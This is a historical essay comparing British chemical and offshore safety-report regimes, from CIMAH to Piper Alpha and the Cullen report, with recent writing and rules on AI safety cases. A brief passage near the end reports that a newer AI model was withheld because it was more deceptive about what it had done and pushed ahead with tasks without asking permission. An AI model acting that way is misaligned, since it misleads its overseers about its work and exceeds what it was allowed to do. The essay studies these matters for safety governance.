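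The most important change to the report was the duty to demonstrate that the necessary measures were in place. This duty, which the 2015 regulations kept, also covered the company's system for managing safety. Ansell and his co-authors, who were consultants to industry, called the difference "demonstrating as opposed to describing". If the chlorine distributor had only one shut-off valve, it would now have to explain why one was enough. MacDonald and Varney expected the existing standard of what was reasonably practicable to be enough, and HSE did not take the duty to mean removing every risk.

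The public gained access to the reports, except for confidential or sensitive information. Operators and local authorities had to test their emergency plans at least every three years. But companies had to review their safety reports only every five years instead of every three, unless new knowledge or a significant change required an earlier review.

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* (COMAH) also put duties on the regulator, which now consisted of HSE and the environment agencies working together. It had to give the operator its conclusions on a report within a reasonable time or prohibit the plant from operating. Under CIMAH, a company might have waited two years for a letter.

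Under the 1998 proposals, a company building an entirely new site would have to wait for the regulator's conclusions before construction and again before operation. An existing site could keep running during the assessment. Britton stressed that its continued operation would not depend on the regulator accepting the report, but the regulator would have to prohibit operation if the safety measures were seriously deficient. The proposals were closer to a permission system than CIMAH had been, especially for new sites.

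HSE also changed how it assessed the reports. It wrote criteria for its assessors. According to Evans, another HSE official, four teams spent three months testing the criteria on reports volunteered by four companies. HSE also drew on its experience of assessing offshore safety cases and licensing nuclear sites to design the process. The assessors would study selected parts of each report in detail, and would not normally visit the site unless they suspected a serious deficiency. Over the following five years, inspectors would check whether the plant matched the report.

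## Why were offshore platforms outside these rules, and what did the Piper Alpha inquiry take from them?

Until 1991, the Department of Energy regulated safety on North Sea oil platforms, under laws that did not require a safety report. An oil terminal on the coast and the platform that supplied it could therefore come under different departments and different rules. HSE took over North Sea safety in 1991, so it could draw on offshore experience when it redesigned its assessment of chemical reports in 1998.

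### The Act of 1971

An Act of 1964 let a minister keep ships at least 500 metres away from an offshore installation, but it did little else for safety. The exploration rig Sea Gem later collapsed, and the inquiry led to the first major offshore safety law, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992).

The *Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971* covered drilling and production in British territorial waters and in designated areas of the continental shelf. It provided for the registration of installations and put each one under a manager, whose powers Barrell compared to those of a ship's master. Ministers made detailed regulations on construction and survey, operational safety and emergency procedures.

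Nuclear inspectors could write different licence conditions for each site. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described a single set of rigid regulations that applied to every offshore installation. Inspectors from the Department's petroleum engineering division enforced them, and independent bodies such as Lloyd's Register and Det Norske Veritas surveyed and certified the installations on the Department's behalf. A platform therefore needed more outside approval than a chemical works did, but its operator did not have to write an account of the major accidents that could happen on it.

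The Health and Safety at Work Act also applied offshore. The Department enforced it there as HSE's agent, so HSE was legally responsible for some offshore safety but did not carry out the inspections.

### Who should regulate the North Sea?

In September 1978 the government appointed a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, a safety consultant and visiting professor, to review the Department's offshore safety regulations and the role of the certifying bodies. The committee met 40 times in about a year and made 14 visits to installations and sites on land (Hansard, 1980). The government published the committee's report on 6 March 1980 (Hansard, 1980). Shortly afterwards the Alexander Kielland, an accommodation rig in the Norwegian sector, capsized and killed 123 people.

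The committee considered who should regulate offshore safety, although its terms of reference did not include that question. Three government bodies shared responsibility, and the committee thought this caused delays and conflicting rules. All eight members wanted a single agency to take the lead. Six chose the petroleum engineering division, while the two trade union members, R. Lyons and J. Miller, wrote a note of dissent in favour of HSE. The six included two consultants to the oil industry and the managing director of Lloyd's Register, one of the certifying bodies the committee was reviewing.

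Hamish Gray, the junior energy minister, accepted the majority's choice. He told the Commons that platforms were unlike anything on land. They had to withstand waves that might occur once in a century, and some of their equipment ran at pressures above 5,000 pounds per square inch. Plant that engineers would spread out on land was packed together at sea, and the crew lived on top of it. He said that only his Department had inspectors who understood all this. The inspectors also needed constant advice from specialists in oil reservoirs, who were scarce and had to stay in the Department to advise ministers on developing the fields.

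David Owen, for the Opposition, moved an amendment to put HSE in charge of all offshore safety. He objected that the Department also had to get as much oil ashore as possible, so its inspectors would have divided loyalties. The mines inspectors were independent of the department that sponsored the coal industry, and the nuclear inspectors had moved to HSE without losing their expertise. Norway had taken offshore safety away from its energy ministry at the end of 1978. The Burgoyne majority thought Norway's rules were "more rigidly and less knowledgeably enforced" and often expensive for operators. Owen took this to mean that cost was the real objection to a tougher regulator.

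In the same debate, Harold Walker, a junior employment minister after Flixborough, said that coal mines and nuclear plants were unusual workplaces too, and thought it absurd to give an industry a separate safety authority for that reason.

Gray had a reasonable case for keeping inspectors close to the reservoir specialists. His argument about the inspectors' own expertise was weaker, because they could have taken that expertise with them to HSE. The Energy Secretary, David Howell, already relied on HSE in another specialised industry, nuclear power.

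The government went ahead with a compromise that made the Energy Secretary responsible for offshore safety, except for the safety of ships and seafarers. The Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, would advise him on policy, but it would normally get its own advice from the petroleum engineering division instead of HSE. Owen called the plan a "dog's breakfast" and pointed out that a rig would come under HSE in harbour and under the Department again when it returned to sea. The division took effective charge on 16 February 1981, when four experienced inspectors joined it from HSE (Hansard's *Offshore Safety* (1981)).

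Burgoyne's other recommendations included some on assessing safety during the design and construction of installations, so offshore regulators already knew of the idea of a safety assessment in 1988. The government accepted nearly all the recommendations, at least in principle. By December 1982 Gray counted 46 of 70 as implemented "in whole or in part" (Hansard (1982)), which does not show how much had changed on the platforms. Five months after Piper Alpha, another energy minister, Peter Morrison, said the current regime closely reflected the Burgoyne committee's recommendations (Hansard (1988)).

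### Why did CIMAH not apply offshore?

Barrell noted in 1992 that CIMAH had not applied offshore, but he did not explain why. The main reason is probably that different bodies were responsible for onshore and offshore safety. HSE had developed the policy behind CIMAH for factories and chemical works. When the government made the regulations in December 1984, another department had been in charge of offshore safety for nearly four years and had its own rules and inspectors.

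CIMAH also aimed to protect people outside the site, which may be at most part of the reason it left out platform crews, since it protected workers too. According to Williams, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards had chosen its list of substances and quantities for their potential to cause serious harm off-site. A platform far out at sea has no neighbours to warn and needs no county emergency plan.

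A third reason is that CIMAH dealt only with accidents involving dangerous substances. The Sea Gem collapsed and the Alexander Kielland capsized, and neither accident depended on how much gas or oil was on board. British officials were still making this distinction in 1992, when the European Community was revising the Seveso Directive. The draft left out offshore installations, and Williams reported that Britain wanted a separate directive for them, covering every source of major accidents, not just dangerous substances.

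These reasons are weakest for the fires and explosions that a leak of oil or gas can cause. Mansfield (1992), in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, pointed out that platforms might handle hydrocarbons similar to those at onshore terminals, at similar or higher pressures. For these hazards, a safety report would have been as relevant to a platform as to a terminal.

### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, light hydrocarbon liquid leaked from a temporary flange in Piper Alpha's gas compression module and exploded. The blast cut off the main power and disabled the control room. Oil fires then spread and burst high-pressure gas pipelines. According to Pape's *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992), the pipelines at first fed the fire with several hundred kilograms of gas a second. Most of the platform eventually fell into the sea. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on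 board and two rescuers. Most of the dead were in the accommodation block, where they had waited while it filled with smoke. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* attributes 109 of the deaths to smoke inhalation, 13 to drowning and 11 to injuries including burns.

### What did Lord Cullen hear?

The Energy Secretary set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen a week after the disaster (Hansard, 1990). Cullen's report came out on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately. He strongly criticised Occidental, the company that ran the platform, and the Department of Energy's inspectors, according to Oil & Gas Journal (1990). He recommended that HSE take over offshore safety regulation from the department, as Lyons and Miller had proposed ten years earlier.

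In Chapter 17 of the report, on safety assessment, Cullen examined CIMAH as a possible model. Much of the industry already supported the general idea. The offshore operators' association had proposed formal safety assessments and a single regulator to the inquiry (Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*). In these assessments, engineers systematically work out what could go wrong on a platform and how serious it would be.

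This was a change from 1980, when, according to Owen, most oil companies wanted the Department of Energy to remain in charge. In the same volume as Mansfield's paper, M. J. Wendes of BP wrote that his company had recognised for some years that the old system of approved standards, certification and inspection could not identify every route to a major accident. He was writing after the disaster, but BP had also spent money on risk assessment for its new developments.

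Industry experts, consultants and regulators from Britain and Norway also told the inquiry that they found quantified risk assessment useful. HSE had used this method at Canvey Island, and its use onshore had grown since then. According to *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, engineers first used it mainly to assess risks to a site's neighbours, then increasingly to assess risks to its workers.

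Pape, who headed the Safety Analysis Branch of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, listed the points that persuaded Cullen. The method was clearly practical for platforms. Many people lived and worked on each one, and the risks were relatively high, so the expense was justified. Platforms also varied less than onshore sites did, and Piper Alpha had shown that these accidents happened. Gray had given several of the same points in 1980 as reasons for keeping platforms under a separate regulator, but Cullen used them to argue for a more thorough assessment than most onshore sites had to provide.

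Norwegian regulators had their own guidelines on assessing the safety of a platform's design. *The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations* (Cox, 1990) cited them as an example of how the offshore industry had mainly used risk assessment for new projects. The British sector already had well over 100 major platforms. Cullen wanted a safety case for every installation, old or new, as CIMAH had required from existing chemical works. But moving a wall costs more on a working platform than at the design stage, and Pape expected what was reasonably practicable to differ between new and old installations.

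Norway also learned from Britain. After evaluating Cullen's report in 1991, its petroleum regulator advised the Norwegian authorities to follow the British reforms closely.

### What did Cullen copy, and what did he change?

According to Mansfield, Cullen wanted the offshore safety case to broadly follow regulation 7 of CIMAH, which had created the safety report. The operator would still identify the hazards, describe the precautions and submit the document to the regulator. Cullen added analyses of how fires might spread, whether the emergency systems would survive an accident, how smoke and gas could enter the accommodation, and how the crew would escape. The table compares the CIMAH report with the offshore safety case that HSE developed from his recommendations.

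| | CIMAH safety report | Offshore safety case, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applied | Sites with specified quantities of dangerous substances | All installations, including mobile ones except in transit |
| Acceptance | Not required | HSE had to accept the case for the installation to operate lawfully |
| Management system | A description of some arrangements, such as training | A demonstration that the whole system was adequate, and arrangements to audit it |
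| Quantified risk assessment | Not required | Required for the refuge, and expected elsewhere where reasonably practicable |
| Refuge for the crew | Not required | Normally required, with protected routes to it and from it |
| Revision | Every three years and before significant changes | Continuing review, with formal submissions at set stages |
| Workforce | No duty to show the report to workers | Consultation, normally through the safety committee |

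The two regimes defined a major accident differently. CIMAH required a dangerous substance to be involved, while the draft offshore regulations also covered helicopter crashes, severe damage to the structure and trapped diving bells. They would also have covered a crane dropping its load on a group of workers and killing five of them.

Barrell considered the management system the heart of the safety case. People independent of the line managers had to audit it periodically. They had to question the company's standards as well as check that staff were following them. HSE took some of its guidance on this from a general booklet about managing safety, which its Accident Prevention Advisory Unit had based on good practice onshore. This part of the offshore regime therefore came more from HSE's wider work than from CIMAH.

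Mansfield thought CIMAH was less specific than the offshore rules about keeping the document up to date. This is only partly fair, because CIMAH had its own rules on revision, but the offshore safety case covered more of the installation's life. Operators had to make submissions at stages when the design or plans could still change, and Barrell wanted the safety case to stay consistent with how people actually ran the platform.

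Offshore operators also had to consult their safety committees on the main parts of the safety case, and a separate 1992 Act protected safety representatives from dismissal or other punishment for doing their job.

### A refuge that lasts an hour

The largest addition was the temporary safe refuge, where the crew could gather and survive while managers decided whether to fight the fire, wait or evacuate. The refuge would usually be all or part of the accommodation block, and it needed protected routes from the rest of the platform and on to the lifeboats and helicopter deck. Pape thought some of the deaths in Piper Alpha's accommodation might have been avoided if people had known how long the block would last and had protected routes out.

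He compared the refuge to the protected control rooms that the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards had discussed for plants on land. Most of the dead at Flixborough had been in the control room. The offshore refuge had to hold everyone on the installation, who might have nowhere else to go.

Cullen wanted operators to show by quantified risk assessment that the refuge met a set standard. In its draft guidance, HSE expected the refuge to last at least an hour and to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of failing within its stated time. The refuge counted as failing if conditions inside became deadly before the crew had time to gather, decide what to do and get away.

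In an invented example, a fire that the refuge should withstand sends smoke to it once every 200 years, and the shutter on an air intake fails to close one time in ten, so smoke gets in once every 2,000 years. An explosion too powerful for the refuge destroys it once every 5,000 years. The total risk of failure is 1/2,000 + 1/5,000, or 0.0007 a year, which meets the standard of 0.001.

The operator would still have to look for improvements, because the basic test remained what was reasonably practicable. A second shutter that failed equally often, but independently, would reduce the total to 0.00025, and the operator would have to fit it if it were cheap. This duty mattered because the standard alone was not very strict. If 100 platforms had each been exactly at the limit, a refuge would have failed about once every ten years.

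Some companies complained during the consultation that HSE had based the refuge requirement too closely on large platforms like Piper Alpha. Barrell agreed that small, mobile or normally unmanned installations might need something different, but the operator would have to make a convincing case for it.

The calculations also needed new methods. Onshore researchers had concentrated on how far a fire, explosion or gas cloud could reach, because the neighbours were some distance away. On a platform, the important effects were within metres of the leak. Onshore models also mostly dealt with gases heavier than air, while the main gas offshore was methane, and the platform's structure changed how it spread. Mansfield warned that onshore leak data would probably overstate some offshore risks. Pape noted that Flixborough resulted immediately from a single failure, whereas Piper Alpha began with a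 smaller failure that escalated. Offshore assessors therefore had to trace how an accident could spread from one part of the platform to the next.

### Acceptance

Cullen's eighth and ninth recommendations explicitly called for the regulator to accept the safety case, which was the clearest legal departure from CIMAH. Some critics thought this went too far beyond the onshore rules. Barrell replied that they had misunderstood Cullen's intentions, and that it made no sense for a regulator to require an operator to demonstrate safety and then not decide whether the operator had done so. He also thought platform workers needed the extra assurance because they were isolated and an accident could spread quickly around them.

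Barrell and Mansfield both explain the offshore rules by comparing them with CIMAH, and neither mentions nuclear licensing. Cullen may therefore not have borrowed acceptance from nuclear licensing, although that also required permission in advance. The two regimes may be alike because both applied to plants where an accident could be too serious to correct afterwards.

Pape stressed that the operator, not HSE, remained responsible for the platform's safety after HSE accepted the safety case. Acceptance meant only that the case satisfied HSE, whose inspectors might first read the supporting studies or visit the platform.

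### From chemical plants to platforms

HSE set up its Offshore Safety Division in April 1991. Barrell, who had worked in HSE's Major Hazards Assessment Unit in 1984, signed his 1992 paper as the division's chief executive. Cullen had recommended that the chief executive develop the new offshore regime, so an official with long experience of chemical hazards was in charge of carrying out Cullen's recommendations.

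In 1984 Barrell had described the CIMAH report as a demonstration of safety. Eight years later he wrote that companies were "merely required to give certain information" in these reports, while an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. He attributed this duty to Cullen's recommendations, but he had wanted the same from chemical companies in 1984.

Mansfield wrote about offshore safety as a risk assessor with experience of chemical safety cases. He worked at the Safety and Reliability Directorate (SRD) in Culcheth, which had done projects for Barrell's unit in the 1980s. Nuclear expertise therefore reached the offshore regime through SRD, as it had reached chemical safety.

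The new division started with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. HSE needed the extra people because it now had to decide on every safety case. The government planned to raise annual spending from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. The offshore regime therefore began with a considerable advantage over CIMAH, which chemical inspectors had taken on while their numbers were falling.

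In March 1992 Parliament passed the Offshore Safety Act, which gave HSE its own power to enforce offshore safety law. It also brought existing offshore laws under the Health and Safety at Work Act, so that ministers could replace the old detailed regulations with goal-setting ones. Until they did, operators would have to follow many of the old rules as well as write safety cases. The government made the safety case regulations that November, and they took effect on 31 May 1993, with a transitional period for existing installations.

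## Does writing on AI safety cases begin the history in 1988, and why?

Of eight texts on AI safety cases written since 2024, none introduces the practice with Piper Alpha or dates it from 1988. Two give another origin. The other six define safety cases, or mention that older industries write them, and then turn to AI.

### The two papers that others build on

The earlier paper is *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues. It covers ways an AI company could argue that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company might show that the system lacks the ability to cause one, or that restrictions such as monitoring would stop it. If it could show neither, it would have to show that the system behaves well even when it could do serious harm. For very advanced systems, the last option is to rely on the judgement of other AI systems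 that have proved trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues introduce the safety case in two sentences. They call it a method of presenting safety evidence that six British industries use, and define it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. For the six industries, they cite a 2016 review by Mark Sujan and colleagues. They don't list the industries at that point or explain how any of them came to use the method.

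Clymer and colleagues borrow several tools from older industries. Their procedure for building a safety case follows methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail. They summarise the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Their grid for grading accidents by likelihood and severity comes from aviation, and it requires a catastrophic accident to be much rarer than a minor one. They also want regulators to publish guidelines for judging safety cases, as the British nuclear regulator does in its safety assessment principles. Those principles are older than Piper Alpha, but they cite the modern version and give no history.

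Seven months later, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommended the method for both company policy and regulation. Their account of its origins is only a few sentences long, but it is the fullest in the eight texts. They write that safety cases emerged in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. They cite a 2011 article by Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, for this. They add that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which they do not name, critics objected that following rules did not encourage developers to assess their systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. Here they cite a 2017 work by Tim Kelly, a British specialist in safety arguments.

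This account fits the North Sea best, because platforms there were subject to rigid rules before Piper Alpha. It fits the chemical industry less well, because the problem at Flixborough was more a lack of rules than their rigidity. The account also leaves out nuclear licensing, which followed a fire in 1957. The collapse of the Sea Gem in the 1960s had the opposite effect, leading to more detailed rules.

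### The other six texts

In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a research programme. It planned to work with companies and research groups on "sketches", partial arguments for the safety of systems more advanced than any that then existed. The institute took its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, a Ministry of Defence document, and gave no history. It expected experience with less capable AI models to be helpful but insufficient, and thought AI had less established theory and practice to draw on than the industries that already used safety cases.

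*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post from the same institute by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, explains how a company could use a safety case to check a system against the company's own safety policy. It calls safety cases a widely used technique and cites four sources for this, including Sujan's review and a 2007 paper by James Inge, but does not explain when or why people started using them.

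In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that AI companies commit to writing safety cases at set stages of development and deployment. He uses the term "AI safety case" for "a new version of safety cases devised for frontier AI systems". He mentions nuclear power and aviation only to point out that AI safety cases are still best guesses compared with those of older industries. He reports that some researchers consider even the name inappropriate for AI.

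*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one argument in detail. An imaginary company pays testers to get harmful help out of an AI assistant, measures how long this takes them, and estimates how many malicious users would make the same effort. The paper's "Safety Cases Background" section covers only a definition and some recent work on AI.

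*Safety Cases Explained*, an introduction for general readers on the website LessWrong, opens with a choice between two aircraft. One has made 100 test flights without crashing, and the makers of the other have analysed every known way it could fail. The second is meant to represent a safety case. Aviation is an awkward example, because aircraft makers obtain approval largely by meeting detailed published requirements. Clymer and colleagues use aviation to illustrate a fixed rule, that a navigation system must be able to place the aircraft within a circle of 10 nautical miles' radius at a specified reliability. An offshore platform would have better illustrated a safety case, though it is less familiar to most readers.

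Of the eight texts, only the 2026 paper by Feakins and colleagues gives a year for the beginning of the history, which it places in the British nuclear industry in 1965. The date comes from the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The date is doubtful, as the text of the 1965 Act shows, but it puts the beginning 23 years before Piper Alpha.

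| Text | Origin given for safety cases | Older industries named as users | Main source for the older practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues | None | Six in Britain, not listed | Sujan's review |
| Buhl, Sett and colleagues | Accidents of the 1960s to 1980s | Nuclear, aviation, petrochemicals, rail and others | Kelly and Leveson |
| AISI | None | None | Defence Standard 00-56 |
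| Buhl, Hilton and colleagues | None | None | Four works, including Sujan and Inge |
| Pistillo | None | Nuclear and aviation | Defence Standard 00-56 |
| Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues | None | None | AI papers only |
| *Safety Cases Explained* | None | Aviation, nuclear, autonomous vehicles | Buhl, Sett and colleagues |
| Feakins and colleagues | British nuclear industry, 1965 | Nuclear, aerospace, automotive, offshore and others | The Nimrod Review |

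Four of these eight writers name nuclear power as a user of safety cases, and only two mention offshore installations. One would expect oil to be more prominent among their examples if they had Piper Alpha in mind. The two who mention offshore installations are also the only two who give an origin for safety cases, and both place it partly or wholly before 1988.

The eight texts make it unlikely that most writing on AI safety cases begins the history in 1988. If half of it did, eight texts chosen at random would all avoid that date only once in 256 times. If one text in ten did, all eight would avoid it about 43% of the time, so an occasional AI text may well start there. The sample is also less varied than a random one, because Buhl and Clymer each worked on two of the texts. It includes no company safety policy and omits the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks.

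### How the history drops out

AI writers often take their account of safety cases from other AI writers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues define the term by citing three earlier AI papers. *Safety Cases Explained* openly relies on Buhl, Sett and colleagues, but leaves out their sentences about accidents and design rules. According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, both use the two 2024 papers to define safety cases. One of those papers gives no origin and the other gives a period of about thirty years, so a reader who follows these citations is unlikely to find any mention of 1988.

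The two papers rely partly on people who asked a similar question about hospitals. Sujan and his colleagues reviewed safety cases in six industries to see whether healthcare providers should write them. Buhl and colleagues also cite *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a 2012 report from the Health Foundation, a British charity. A hospital manager or an AI company deciding whether to adopt the method needs to know how it works, what it costs and whether it helps, but not which accident came first.

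Defence is another source, and four of the eight texts use or cite the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case. It became the usual definition for people who want to stress the argument as well as the evidence. Buhl and colleagues note that the ministry requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys. A writer who starts from the defence standard can define a safety case without mentioning Windscale, Flixborough or the North Sea.

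The Nimrod Review is also about defence. Feakins and colleagues took a date from it, while Clymer and colleagues took Haddon-Cave's proposal to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would make reviewers look for ways a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues changed the proposal so that outside experts would write a risk case alongside the company's safety case. The review also discusses the origins of safety cases, but they used it for its criticism.

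AI researchers similarly had a history available in Inge's paper, *The Safety Case, Its Development and Use in the United Kingdom*, but used it for other purposes. Buhl and colleagues cite it to show that many industries use safety cases, and to support the point that a written argument makes it easier to see what follows when a piece of evidence changes. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues cite it only to show that the technique is widely used.

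The specialists do not agree on a date either. Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, is one of the three authors who chose 1965, but he and two other colleagues had also placed the beginning in the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Both dates point to reactors, and the gap is small compared with the age of the practice. Still, the discrepancy suggests that even people who have spent their careers on safety cases repeat the origin from whichever source is at hand, because their argument does not depend on it.

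This is reasonable in a paper about method. The date of the first safety case has no bearing on the quality of the calculation by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. It is less satisfactory when a paper relies on the record of older industries, because "six industries in the UK" covers regimes with very different rules.

### Where does 1988 come from?

Piper Alpha led to the offshore safety case, so an account of North Sea regulation has good reason to begin in 1988. It is a mistake to treat the start of the offshore regime as the start of safety cases in general, though somebody might do so for several possible reasons.

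The simplest reason is probably that the offshore regulations of 1992 have "safety case" in their title, unlike the nuclear Acts and CIMAH. Anyone who searches British law for the phrase will easily find the offshore rules and may miss the other two regimes. Even Feakins and colleagues, who prefer a nuclear origin, cite the 1992 offshore regulations as their example of a law that requires a safety case, though newer regulations have replaced them.

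Ministers used the phrase "safety case" for reactors and chemical works before Piper Alpha, but they did so in parliamentary answers that engineers and AI researchers are unlikely to read.

Piper Alpha is also a much shorter story. One accident led to one inquiry and then to regulations in a little over four years. The chemical story includes two accidents, an expert committee and a European directive, and the nuclear one is hard to separate from insurance. A writer with two sentences for the history will find Piper Alpha easier to cover accurately.

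Cullen's report is public and easy to quote, which may have helped. The Flixborough inquiry and the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards also published their reports, so this can't be the whole reason. But someone looking for an official statement in favour of safety cases would find much more in Cullen's report than in the Flixborough court's, because the court left the wider policy to the committee.

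Secrecy is a weaker explanation. Few outsiders saw the early nuclear and chemical documents, which may be why early examples are hard to find. But the Sizewell B inquiry had examined a nuclear operator's case in public, so anyone writing about safety cases in the 1980s had a large record to use.

The meaning of the term matters more. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case is an argument about outcomes, and that a collection of information or a checklist of good practice is not enough. By that standard, a CIMAH report could be complete without being a safety case. *Arguing Safety*, Kelly's doctoral thesis at York, set out a systematic approach to such arguments at the end of the 1990s. Engineers widely adopted Goal Structuring Notation, and three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation, according to evidence from 2014 that Feakins and colleagues cite.

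Writers who use "safety case" to mean this kind of argument are right to start in the 1990s, and Piper Alpha is the obvious British disaster just before that decade. But the 1992 regulations did not prescribe the form of an argument either, so a definition strict enough to exclude the chemical reports of the 1980s would also exclude some of the early offshore safety cases.

### Deepwater Horizon

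An American disaster is another reason the North Sea dominates the history. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. The following January, a presidential commission recommended that the United States manage offshore risks with an approach similar to the North Sea safety case, which would require each operator to deal with the dangers of its own installation.

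Americans were now debating whether to import a British system for oil rigs, so they had little reason to go back to reactors or nylon works. Someone who first heard of safety cases in 2011 could easily have concluded that the practice began with Piper Alpha. Leveson published her article on safety cases that year, and both 2024 AI papers cite it, so some of what AI researchers know about the subject does come from this period.

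The American debate is a plausible reason for the wider popularity of 1988 as a starting date, but there is no sign that the AI papers took the date from it. Clymer and colleagues cite Leveson for the criticism that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that reviewers may not notice. Buhl and colleagues cite her for the sectors in which safety cases emerged, and for doubts about whether anyone can review them effectively.

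### The offshore model without its date

Writers on AI safety cases may still have drawn more on the offshore regime than their histories suggest. Buhl and colleagues describe nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemicals, and railways as industries in which "a regulator must approve a safety case" before licensing anybody to build or operate a facility. That description is close to the offshore rule but wrong for onshore chemical works, which do not get a licence to operate on the basis of their safety reports.

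Several of the other texts assume the same sequence of writing, review and permission. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram in which a writer sends the safety case to a team of critics, who either return it or pass it to a decision-maker. Pistillo wants companies to promise not to develop or release a system further until a safety case shows it is safe. In one scenario in *Safety Cases Explained*, the American government reviews a safety case and approves a model for release.

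This does not prove that any of them copied the North Sea regime. Nuclear licensing also required permission in advance, and an AI company could arrive at the same sequence by considering how it makes any large decision. But the chemical industry did not follow this sequence under CIMAH.

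## What do the earlier regimes add to the argument over AI safety cases?

Buhl and colleagues make three main claims for AI safety cases. A safety case can suit a new kind of system, because the developer chooses how to assess the system. It draws on the expertise of the people who built the system. Companies can start writing safety cases before any law requires them. Buhl and colleagues say that the nuclear and petrochemical industries use safety cases, but they don't check their claims against the history of either industry. That history supports the first two claims with some qualifications, and it supports the third least.

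### What AI companies have to write now

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply. Companies that sign the code send the European Commission's AI Office a safety and security report on each of their most capable models. OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

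California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (TensorFeed). It requires large developers to publish a framework each year explaining how they identify, reduce and manage catastrophic risks (Aesop Academy, 2026). They also publish a shorter report when they release a new model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework explaining how it meets both the Californian and the European rules.

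On 28 September 2026, OpenAI made a more demanding proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calling for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases as a process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

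| | Who writes | Who receives | Can anyone refuse? | When it is due | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing, as of 1974 | Licensee | NII, for the minister | Yes, at each stage | Before the licence, construction, operation and important changes | Little, apart from public inquiries |
| CIMAH safety report | Site operator | HSE | No, though HSE could prohibit dangerous work | Three months before a new activity; July 1989 for most existing sites | Hazard and emergency information, but not the report |
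| Offshore safety case, 1992 | Operator | HSE | Yes | Before operation and at other set stages | No duty to publish; workers had a right to consultation |
| EU model report | Developer | AI Office | Not in advance, though the Commission can act against a model | Before the model goes on the EU market, with later updates | A summary, where it would help to reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | The public, with some summaries for a state office | No | Framework every year; model report at release | Both documents, with sensitive parts removed |
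| OpenAI's proposal | The team training the model | Senior leaders, with access for an oversight committee and auditors | Yes, any senior reviewer | Before starting or continuing a training run | Findings after serious incidents |

The two AI laws are closest to CIMAH, a comparison that Buhl and colleagues do not make. Like CIMAH, they require a company to write the document but not to wait for anyone to agree with it. OpenAI's proposal includes a power to refuse, as nuclear licensing and the offshore rules did, but the people who hold it work for OpenAI. They are in a similar position to the Atomic Energy Authority's Safety Branch, which answered to the Authority. In one respect California does better than all three British regimes, because anyone can read a developer's framework and criticise it.

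California also makes a company follow the framework it has published, much as a nuclear licensee had to follow its own operating rules. But the licensee needed the minister's approval to change a rule, while an AI company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. For example, under one of OpenAI's internal rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). A nuclear operator with a rule like that could not have extended the 30 minutes to two hours without the minister's approval.

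### Does a safety case suit a new technology?

British nuclear inspectors made nearly the same argument in 1974, when they explained why they set goals for reactor designs instead of detailed standards. They later dealt with two types of gas-cooled reactor and a water-cooled one under the same Acts. That is good evidence for the first claim, since a regime based on detailed rules for Magnox reactors would have needed new rules for each new type.

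The inspectors also had years to adjust, because stations took a long time to build. OpenAI, by contrast, was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Under CIMAH's three-month rule for important modifications, it would have had to report on GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

A report on the first model would also have been a poor guide to the second. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the company cancelled the release because the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. The upgrade had made the model less safe, just as the temporary pipe made the Flixborough plant less safe. But OpenAI tested its change before release and found the problem, whereas Nypro never worked out how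 strong its pipe was.

Flexibility helps with a new technology only if the developer redoes the work for each version. Even for a single reactor design, the Magnox operators had to review the effects of corrosion every year.

### Who knows most about the system?

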